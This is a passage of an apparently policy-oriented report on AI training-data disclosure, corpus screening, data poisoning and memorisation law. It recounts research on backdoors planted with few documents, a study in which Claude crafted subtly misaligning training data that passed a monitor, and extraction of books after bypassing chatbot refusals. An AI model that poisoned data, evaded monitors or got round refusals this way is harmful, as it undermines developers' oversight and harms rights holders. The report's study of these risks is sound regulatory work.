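A summary can wrongly list data that the developer did not use, or omit data that it did use. Omissions are much harder to detect, since an outsider has to know what to look for. In a copyright case against it, Meta listed nine magazine issues, spread over seventeen years, as the magazines it had used in training. The judge said that the figure "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A judge with such doubts may have grounds to order a further search of the corpus, but still cannot tell from the doubts alone which issues are missing.

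The most obvious way to check whether a model trained on a work is to prompt it to reproduce the work. A close copy of a long, distinctive passage is good evidence that the model trained on it. If the model doesn't produce a copy, that proves little, because a model can store material without reproducing it when prompted, and even determined attackers cannot extract everything in a training corpus.

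Membership tests estimate whether a model trained on a particular document. Training lowers a model's loss on the text it uses, so a tester can compare the loss on the suspect document with the loss on similar documents that could not have been in its training data. Suppose the loss is 1.9 on an essay published in 2022 and averages 2.4 on essays that the same author wrote after the model's training ended. The gap suggests that the model trained on the 2022 essay. But the loss could also be lower because the essay uses plainer language than the later ones, or because the model trained on other sites that quoted it at length.

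Errors matter most when few of the suspect works were in the corpus. Suppose a test flags 80 per cent of the pictures a model trained on and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. An illustrators' union submits 1,000 drawings, of which 20 were in the corpus. The test flags 16 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980, so about three flags in four are wrong. The union could use these results to decide which works to ask about, but it would be unwise to sue over a single flag.

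The difficulty remains even when inspectors have the corpus itself. They often search for shared runs of words, called n-grams. The sentence "The old lighthouse keeper counted every passing ship" contains four runs of five words. Changing "keeper" to "guard" breaks all four, so a search for five-word matches will miss the sentence. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models pieced together passages word for word from fragments, although their training data contained none of the passages' n-grams. A developer could therefore report truthfully that a text search had found no match, even though its model could reproduce the text.

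Authors can make later checks for whether a model trained on their work far more reliable by adding a marker, or canary, before they publish. An author might draw one of 1,000 random strings by lot and hide it in a web page. If a model did not train on that page, there is only a one in 1,000 chance that its loss will be lower on the hidden string than on all the other 999. Illustrators can similarly add a faint statistical pattern to their pictures. The marker has to survive the developer's data cleaning and leave a measurable trace in the model, which a string that appears only once may not do. Markers also can't help with copies already published without them.

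Developers could supply stronger evidence themselves. Before training, a developer would publish a hash, a short code computed from the exact contents of the corpus. The developer would later prove mathematically that every training step used only data consistent with that hash. Shen and colleagues list this as a subject for research. One weakness is that even the smallest change to a file produces a different hash. Such a proof would stop a developer from secretly swapping one corpus for another, but someone would still have to search the corpus for the heron.

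### The comparison with nutrition labels

Advocates of disclosure often compare training-data summaries to nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues argue that the history of American food labels should worry these advocates, and identify three gaps between the intended and actual effects of disclosure laws.

The specification gap is the mismatch between a law's aim and the information it requires. AB 2013 makes a developer reveal whether its datasets include personal information. The answer is yes for almost any model trained on the web, so individuals can't learn from it whether their own data was used. They would need a membership query, which checks whether particular data is in the training set, and an auditor assessing whether the data is representative would need a sample. For some aims, no disclosure about data would be enough. Developers can correct for skewed data during training,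 or produce a biased model from balanced data, so anyone checking for discrimination has to examine how the model behaves.

US food labelling law requires more of companies than anyone enforces. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48 per cent of the products it randomly sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Federal law allows competitors, but not consumers, to sue. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its claims to use pomegranate juice, while federal officials were investigating POM's own health claims.

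AB 2013 does not name an agency to enforce it. California's attorney general can probably act under the state's general law on unfair competition, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure. The illustrator's loss, if any, comes from the use of the heron, so copyright law offers a better claim. Developers also have an incentive to write vague summaries, because a frank one can give evidence to people with copyright or privacy claims worth far more than the penalty for vagueness.

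A laboratory can check a food label by measuring the sugar in a jar of sauce, but nobody can check a data summary by recovering a list of sources from the finished model. However, only a small number of companies train the largest models, so an agency with the power to inspect their records could check every company. The FDA could never check all the hundreds of thousands of claims on food sold in American shops.

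The impact gap arises when a correct disclosure doesn't change what companies do. Consumers may not understand the information. American home-loan applicants face up to 50 disclosure forms, yet predatory lending has continued. Consumers may also have no alternative, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. Companies may also find a way to comply without changing anything. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because declaring too much is less risky than declaring too little. Google's statement that datasets "may include" copyrighted material is similarly low-risk, because it is true whatever they contain.

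Shen and colleagues recommend that lawmakers give each disclosure one clear purpose and write it for journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can interpret it for everyone else. This is sensible advice, but it helps the public more than the illustrator, because a journalist can report that a company scraped an art platform but cannot find out whether it kept a particular drawing.

Orr objects to listing a corpus's contents because a list does not explain why the developer included them, and outsiders cannot challenge a choice they do not know was made. For instance, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, but the public does not know how the crawlers discover pages or decide which to fetch first. Research on crawlers has found that such settings can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites belonging to institutions. Orr adds that dataset documents tend to be written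 afterwards and to make a messy series of decisions look orderly.

The objection is strongest where the concern is bias. If a model serves Welsh speakers badly, it helps to know that a quality filter removed most Welsh pages, which a list of the remaining sources would not reveal. For a copyright holder, why a work was used matters much less than whether it was used. Developers can also invent reasons more easily than contents, so requiring a written rationale could produce even more of the tidy stories that Orr criticises. Regulators would do better to ask for the filtering code and a record of how much each filter removed. Shen and colleagues note that inspectors can confirm how a developer processed its data by reading the source code.

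### The case against California's law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint, which called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, described the law as "modest on its face" but thought the case worth following for its constitutional arguments.

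xAI makes three of them. It contends that datasets are valuable because rivals do not know about them, so forced disclosure takes its property in breach of the Fifth Amendment. Even a partial list of sources, it says, could tip off competitors about what to collect. It also claims that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and does so to influence the views that its models express. Finally, it calls the law too vague to obey, because the text does not define "dataset" or "data point" and its twelve topics are not a complete list. In asking for an injunction, the company added that it could never recover its compliance costs from the state, as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reported.

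California replies that the summaries are facts about a product, which help people choose between models and judge where a model's biases or weaknesses may come from. Bonta called them "classic commercial speech" in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state's lawyers also point out that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish.

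Whether the law survives depends largely on how strictly the courts review it. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would have to show that the law is closely fitted to a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test. Intermediate scrutiny requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most relaxed standard applies to factual, uncontroversial disclosures that do not impose an undue burden. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out the argument that review should be relaxed because such laws give the public accurate product information that makers would otherwise control.

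District Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026, treating the summaries as commercial speech and applying intermediate scrutiny. He rejected the idea that no consumer could use the information, giving the example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He found nothing in the text to suggest that California was trying to control models' output. On vagueness, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. He also criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

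The state won narrowly. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on its free-speech claim, though not a likelihood, and that evidence might yet show that high-level summaries are of limited use to consumers. OpenAI and Google have disclosed so little in their summaries so far that it is hard to see what trade secrets the law destroys, but the same vagueness makes it hard for California to prove that buyers benefit. Requiring more detail would strengthen both the state's argument about consumers and xAI's argument about trade secrets.

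xAI appealed, and the district court paused its own proceedings. At the hearing in the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question goes to a real weakness in the drafting, because the law requires a summary "including, but not limited to" the twelve topics. A legislature could remove it by making the list complete.

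The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers must keep publishing summaries in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, but the judges' reasoning could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear for the disclosure duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law if the court adopts strict scrutiny. The court's rulings bind federal courts only in California and eight other western states, so SB 53 would be directly exposed, while courts in New York and Illinois could decide whether to follow. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten other laws less, since it would depend on the specific information AB 2013 demands and its wording.

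## Screening a corpus too large to read

A developer has to decide what to leave out of its corpus. Developers drop spam and garbled pages because these make a model worse. They may also remove pornography, private details, instructions for making weapons, and text planted to change how the model behaves. Software does nearly all of this screening, and people check a tiny part of the results.

### How developers filter

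The easiest way to screen a corpus is to accept or reject whole sources. One line in a list of blocked domains can keep out millions of pages of spam, and a crawler can skip sites whose owners have asked not to be crawled. But this method is crude, and a developer that blocks a health forum for its quack remedies also loses the answers nurses posted there.

Software then removes exact copies, which it finds by comparing hashes. This step removed more than half of the web pages Reflection had gathered for Beam. Developers also compare overlapping runs of words to find near-copies, and discard documents that share most of these runs. Removing duplicates saves computing power and reduces memorisation, because a model is more likely to store a passage that appears many times in its training data.

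Keyword lists are fast, and an inspector can read them, but they ignore context. A list that includes "anthrax" will flag a leaflet for cattle farmers and a fan page for the heavy metal band Anthrax, and it will miss a document that uses only a technical name. A trained classifier does better. It is a small model that learns from documents labelled by people or by a larger model. It gives each new document a score, and the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold. But the filter itself becomes opaque, since no line of code explains why the leaflet scored 0.3 and a news report 0.7.

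Developers often combine keyword lists with classifiers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) used a keyword list to pick out documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then ran a classifier on only those documents. The filtering took less than one per cent of the computing power needed for training. This approach misses harmful documents that contain none of the listed words, because they never reach the classifier.

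Finally, people read samples of what the filter kept and what it removed, and engineers adjust the lists and thresholds.

### Two kinds of error

A filter can keep a harmful document or remove a harmless one, and moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. In a hypothetical corpus of one billion documents, of which one million are harmful, a lenient setting might catch 80 per cent of the harmful documents and wrongly remove 0.1 per cent of the rest. The filter would then miss 200,000 harmful documents and discard about one million harmless ones. A strict setting might catch 99 per cent of the harmful documents and wrongly remove 5 per cent of the rest, which would reduce the misses to 10,000 but discard about 50 million harmless documents.

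Even when web text is plentiful, losing a twentieth of the corpus can matter, because the losses are unlikely to be spread evenly. A filter for sexual content is most likely to wrongly remove pages about contraception or breast cancer, and a filter for hacking material is most likely to wrongly remove the manuals that administrators use to defend their networks. The model will give worse answers on those subjects, and its users won't know why.

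When a filter wrongly removes harmless text, the developer ends up with a weaker product, but when it misses dangerous material, the public bears much of the harm. A company left to itself will therefore tend to filter dangerous material leniently. Where the state punishes misses heavily, as China does with political content, companies will discard a good deal of harmless text to be safe. A regulator therefore needs to see how often a filter makes each kind of error.

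### China's numerical standard

China has the most specific rules on screening. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. GB/T 45654-2025 is recommended rather than compulsory, but officials can use it when registering and testing services that could shape public opinion, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it.

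| What the checker examines | Amount | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before collection and again afterwards | A random sample of unstated size | At most 5 per cent illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered data, read by people | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96 per cent acceptable |
| Filtered data, checked by software | At least 10 per cent of each type | At least 98 per cent acceptable |
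| Collection records for data the company gathered itself | At least 1,000 items | Records for every item |
| Whether anyone had forbidden collection | 100 of those items | None forbidden |

The first row comes from the main text of the standard, and the others from an appendix of reference methods. The main text also requires companies to filter all training data. The appendix calls for a keyword list of at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly. "Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of content, including incitement to subvert state power, obscenity, age discrimination, defamation and copyright infringement. A democracy would want a very different list, but it could check data the same way.

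The sample of 4,000 is large enough to measure the share of unacceptable documents. If 5 per cent of the filtered corpus is unacceptable, readers will find about 200 bad documents, more than the 160 allowed, and the corpus will have less than a one per cent chance of passing. If the true share is 3 per cent, they will find about 120 and the corpus will almost certainly pass. These odds are practically the same for a million documents as for a trillion, because the precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the corpus.

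The rule on sources is weaker because it sets no sample size. Suppose one page in ten on a website is unacceptable, twice the limit. A company that checks 20 pages has about a 39 per cent chance of finding at most one bad page, which would allow it to collect the whole site. With 400 pages, the chance of wrongly passing the site drops below one in a thousand. An inspector can catch these errors by drawing a larger sample from the sources that passed narrowly.

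Companies could also exploit the Chinese standard's definition of a source, which may be a domain, a data provider or an open dataset. A supplier whose collection is 12 per cent unacceptable could blend it with twice as much clean text and sell the result as a single dataset that is only 4 per cent unacceptable. Checking the text by original domain as well as by supplier would expose the blend.

Even a corpus that passes may contain a lot of bad material, since 4 per cent of a billion documents is 40 million. The count also gives an insult the same weight as a bomb recipe. Other parts of the standard look almost impossible to meet. For instance, every item containing personal information in another random sample of 4,000 needs the person's consent or another lawful basis. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, thinks it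 unclear whether the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

A pass rate suits material that is common enough to appear in a sample. But data poisoning, or placing material in a corpus to change how a model trained on it behaves, can work with very little material. Anyone can publish a web page, and a developer's crawler may collect it along with billions of others.

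Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1 per cent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus. By comparison, 0.1 per cent of a corpus of 260 billion tokens would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. The planted documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, a certain phrase was meant to make the model produce gibberish.

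The team measured the result by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model choosing blindly among ten equally likely words has a perplexity of ten. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100. The largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more planted documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens.

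These models were small by current standards, and gibberish is a fairly harmless thing to teach a model. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and found that more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. But developers can't rely on that. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic in which a backdoor survived ordinary post-training on clean data, and larger models were more susceptible. However, the planted text was 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, a far larger share than in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and the largest model had only 4 billion weights.

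Suppose that 250 planted documents are hidden in a corpus of one billion, and that inspectors read the 4,000 items that the Chinese standard recommends. The chance that they draw at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the sample has to contain n documents, where

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 250/1,000,000,000) ≈ 12 million

Reading that sample at a minute per document would take more than a hundred people a full working year. The required sample grows to about 1.2 billion documents for Reflection's collection of 97 billion.

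An inspector who draws a planted document must also recognise it. The software check in the Chinese standard covers a tenth of the data, so it would take in about 25 of the 250 planted items, but a filter built to find obscenity or sedition is not designed to flag them. In the study reported by 凤凰网, the attack used enough text that a sample of 4,000 documents would probably include about four planted ones. But they looked like ordinary software development notes, so a reader might well have passed all four.

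AI reviewers are not yet a reliable substitute for human ones. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) had language models look for one kind of planted training data, and only 4.5 per cent of the items they flagged were planted. The paper also shows that testing a model too early can miss backdoors. After the first stage of post-training, the backdoors worked at most 0.2 per cent of the time, so a tester could easily have declared the model clean. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the rate to between 40 and 98 per cent on prompts like those used in training.

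Sampling sets an upper limit on how common something is, so a clean sample is good evidence that a corpus isn't full of pornography, but almost no evidence that nobody has poisoned it. If readers examine 4,000 random documents and find none harmful, they can be 95 per cent confident that harmful documents make up less than about 0.075 per cent of the corpus, provided they can recognise one. In a corpus of a billion documents, that limit still allows about 750,000 harmful ones, 3,000 times as many as the attack needed.

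Developers need ways other than screening to protect against poisoning. They can record where each document came from, limit how much any little-known source contributes, and test the finished model for backdoors. The Chinese standard requires regular backdoor checks but does not specify a method, and a test will usually miss a backdoor unless the tester uses the trigger.

### What filtering does to a model's abilities

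Filtering works better against knowledge that a model can only acquire from a large body of text. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on an ordinary corpus and some on one without the documents their filter had flagged as relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject but did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added in post-training.

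Screening dangerous information out of training data matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. Someone who downloads a model can easily undo its training to refuse dangerous requests, but has to supply any knowledge it never learned. However, filtered models have still been able to use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine may find and use what its developer left out.

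In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training corpus and reinforcement-learning exercises for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading commercial model, but kept general coding, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it did not want to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

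Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, so their effect can be measured. That version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, and the released model solved 81 per cent, according to Constantin's (2026) *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. They also put the released model below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model that scored 85.7 per cent, so Moonshot met its own aim on this test. But the released model is still far better at hacking than the previous Kimi model, which scored 33.3 per cent.

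One likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing one, and Moonshot wanted the model to stay good at repair. Another is that the cuts probably did not affect what K3 had already learned in pretraining, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered before pretraining began and removed specialised facts rather than a general skill. A legislator should expect filtering to work better on specialised facts, such as a recipe, than on general skills, and should ask for a comparison like Moonshot's before accepting that a filter has made a model safe.

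### Data that passes the screen and still does harm

Screening can miss harmful training data because such data does not always look harmful. Further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect medical advice, can make a model misbehave on quite different subjects, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites several studies that produced this effect with harmless or unrelated data.

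In an Anthropic study, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed the company's Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave and still pass a monitor similar to the one Anthropic uses. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences besides screening. Even so, the result is a reason to give the details of a filter to a regulator and keep them out of the public summary, where an attacker could use them for practice.

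Inspecting a dataset by itself also may not reveal how it will affect a model when combined with other data. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the same examples can have almost no effect in one training set and create a hidden backdoor in another, depending on the clean data around them. The study used small models and datasets built for the purpose, so nobody yet knows how often this happens in practice. Still, the finding weakens the case for certifying datasets one by one, because a developer that buys five approved collections has no guarantee that the mixture is safe.

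The share of bad items is also a poor measure of the danger. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5 per cent of the harmful examples produced misaligned behaviour up to 60 per cent of the time, while a different 5 per cent produced it 20 per cent of the time. A percentage limit like China's would treat the two selections alike.

### What a rule can ask for

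A regulator can require developers to show how they screened a corpus and how well the screening worked, though no rule can guarantee that the corpus is clean. Their record of the screening should include the code, keyword lists, thresholds and dates, and how much each step removed from each source. If a developer wrote this record afterwards to please the inspector, rerunning the code on a small part of the original data would reveal that, because the numbers would not match those in the record.

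Developers should report a filter's rates of wrongful removals and misses for each kind of harmful material. To estimate wrongful removals, staff can read a random sample of the documents it removed. Misses are harder to measure because a sample of the remaining documents may contain no examples of rare harmful material. Instead, testers can add 1,000 known harmful documents to a copy of the data and count how many the filter catches. If it catches 950, its true catch rate for documents of that kind is about 95 per cent, give or take 1.4 points. A developer could inflate this rate by choosing obvious examples, so the regulator should keep its own test set and compare the results.

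Records of origin should state where, when and through which supplier the developer obtained each document. If someone later discovers a planted page, staff can use the records to find everything else from the same source and every model trained on it. China's check of 1,000 random items is a sensible way to test such records. An entry that names only a data broker fails the test, because the broker may not know where the text came from.

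Developers should also keep a random sample of the corpus so that an inspector can check their figures later. But investigating a planted phrase discovered after two years requires searching the whole corpus, and keeping all of it is manageable. At 0.24 tokens per byte, Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens come to roughly 100 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard drives. A retention rule would need exceptions for material that is illegal to possess, such as images of child abuse, for which the developer should keep only the hash and a record of the removal.

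## Dealing with personal data and copyrighted works inside a trained model

Deleting a file from a training corpus does not change a model that has already trained on it. The model may still reproduce pages of a deleted novel or output a nurse's home address from a deleted copy of a leaked staff list. The novelist can turn to copyright law and the nurse to data protection law, but legislators wrote both with files and databases in mind. Courts and regulators now have to decide whether a model's weights can contain a novel or an address.

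### How researchers measure memorisation

A model has memorised a passage if its weights hold enough of it for the model to reproduce it. To test this, a researcher gives the model the words that come before the passage and records the probability it assigns to each correct next token. The probability of reproducing the whole passage is the product of these:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives the tokens in a 50-token passage (about 38 words) an average probability of 0.99, its chance of producing the whole passage exactly is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. An average of 0.95 gives 7.7 per cent, and 0.90 gives about 0.5 per cent. The average here is the geometric mean, so one unlikely token can lower it sharply. If the model gives 49 tokens a probability of 0.99 and the last one 0.001, perhaps because the researcher's edition has a misprint there, the chance drops to 0.06 per cent. For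 this reason, studies of whole books often count near-exact copies as well as exact ones.

The product is also e⁻ⁿᴸ, where L is the average loss on the passage. At a loss of 2.30, the loss for "Snow fell overnight" in the first section, the chance of producing a particular run of 50 tokens is about one in 10⁵⁰. That almost rules out coincidence, except with text that anyone could predict, such as a multiplication table or a standard software licence.

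Personal details are shorter than copyrighted passages, so they need a different test of memorisation, based on how easily a model could guess them. Seven unknown digits of a telephone number have ten million possible combinations, so a model that gives the right ones a fifth of the time has memorised them. A correct year of birth is much weaker evidence, because the model could have guessed it from the person's career.

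In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation of 200 books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books completely, including the first Harry Potter novel, and could reproduce almost all of that novel from its opening words. In an earlier version of the study, this model had at least an even chance of producing the correct text for 42 per cent of the novel's 50-token passages, compared with 4.4 per cent for a Meta model of similar size from 2023.

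Companies that run a model on their own servers can train it to refuse such requests and filter its answers. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models with such protections. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, and Grok 3 produced 70.3 per cent, though the researchers did not try to bypass either model's safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed theirs. Claude then produced 95.8 per cent of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4 per cent. All four models are now out of date, extraction failed for some books, and a novel so widely quoted online is an extreme case. Still, the results show that a chatbot's refusal to recite a book is poor evidence that its weights don't contain it.

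### Whether a model contains personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. If a model's weights contain such information, people can ask the developer what the model holds about them and have that information erased, and companies that run copies of the model also have duties under the GDPR. Otherwise, these rights apply only to the training data and the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

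Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper in July 2024 that language models store no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and leaves only mathematical relations between them, so no part of the weights refers to a particular person. It knew that researchers had recovered training data from models, but thought this generally took disproportionate effort. In its view, a company may lawfully run a model even if the developer broke data protection law in training it, though people can still object to a chatbot's output about them.

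The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position that December. It held in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must examine each model. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in its corpus, and that queries would produce such data, even unintentionally. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

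The evidence on memorisation supports the Board's position. Hamburg's reasoning about tokens also applies to novels, yet Llama 3.1 can reproduce one. But Hamburg is probably right about most individuals, since information about someone named once in an old club newsletter is unlikely to be recoverable from a model.

The Board did not say how small a likelihood must be to count as insignificant. Suppose a chatbot gives out the nurse's address in one of every million answers about the hospital. An inspector who asks a thousand questions will almost certainly miss it, but if the public asks 20 million a year, the chatbot will disclose the address about 20 times. An authority could make the test workable by setting a maximum probability of disclosure and stating how many attempts it assumes.

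According to the Board, if a developer trained a model unlawfully and personal data remains in it, later use of the model may also be unlawful. It also says that a business adopting the model should check how the developer trained it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to call their models anonymous, and authorities should ask to see the extraction tests behind the claim.

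Developers also need a legal basis for training on personal data. Most rely on "legitimate interests", which requires weighing the company's purpose against people's rights. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne used this reasoning when it refused to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Those users had been able to object beforehand.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this basis for AI development into the GDPR, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. People would have an unconditional right to object to this use of their data. The proposal would also allow sensitive data, such as details of someone's health, to remain if the developer had taken steps to keep it out. A developer that found such data would have to remove it. If that took disproportionate effort, as it often would with a finished model, the developer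 would instead have to keep the data out of the model's answers, for example with a filter.

The package would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would count as personal only for an organisation reasonably able to identify the person. In February 2026, the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged legislators to drop this change. The narrower definition could matter a good deal for models, because a company that downloads weights might argue that it cannot identify anyone in them.

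### Whether a model contains copies of works

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart and reached opposite results on whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In the Munich case, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI did not dispute having trained on the lyrics. The court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained reproductions of them. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* explains that it made no difference that the weights held the lyrics only as probability values. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported that the appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026.

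The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that Stability had trained the model in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the country. The High Court found that Stable Diffusion did not "store or reproduce" Getty's images, as quoted in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

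The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA showed that the chatbot produced lyrics in response to simple prompts, whereas Getty did not argue that the weights contained particular photographs. A British judge who saw a model reproduce a whole novel might well reach a different conclusion about that model.

In July 2026 the Munich court extended its reasoning to music. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose software generates songs from short text prompts. According to Conventus Law, Suno had trained on millions of recordings taken from YouTube after getting around a barrier against downloading. GEMA picked six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and entered only the title, lyrics and a style, repeating each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The software returned the original melodies. Lyrics influence which notes carry the stress but do not determine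 a tune, so the court concluded that the melodies came from the model. The court did not require an exact copy, and compared the model's weights to an MP3 file, which also discards detail.

A model far too small to hold its whole training corpus still has room for many of the works that appear most often in that corpus. Suno objected that its weights could not hold even 1 per cent of its training data, but GEMA claimed only that the model had stored six famous songs. Text models are also much smaller than their training data. A model with 100 billion two-byte weights takes up 200 gigabytes, while a corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 62 terabytes, some 300 times as much. A novel of 100,000 words, however, takes up little more than half a megabyte.

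The court was less convincing about the repeated prompts. It reasoned correctly that entering the same prompt again does not steer the model, but each repetition adds another chance of an accidental match. If one generated song in 1,000 resembled the original by accident, the chance of at least one resemblance in 176 attempts would be about 16 per cent. The judges compared the melodies note by note, so accidental matches were probably much rarer. A claimant could settle the point by running the same test on songs released after the training ended.

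EU law allows developers to copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. The Munich judges accepted that this exception can cover copies made while assembling a corpus. They held that it does not cover memorised works, because storing a song in a model goes beyond analysing it. They added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Taken literally, that would make most unlicensed training on such works unlawful, since no developer can guarantee that a model will memorise nothing. Suno can appeal the ruling.

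Critics of the Munich approach distinguish the model from the copies its developer makes while building it. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* accepts that collecting and processing texts involves ordinary copying, but points out that nobody can open the finished weights and read a song. IE-Forum's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* compares training to a person who reads a text in one country and recites it in another. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* proposes that a copy exists only if people can perceive it through normal use of the medium.

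Under that last test, the copy in the weights would cease to exist in law if a company added a filter to its chatbot, and would exist again once the company removed it. A more stable test is whether someone with the weights can recover a substantial part of the work, which researchers can already measure. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first Harry Potter novel but may contain no copy of most other books it was trained on.

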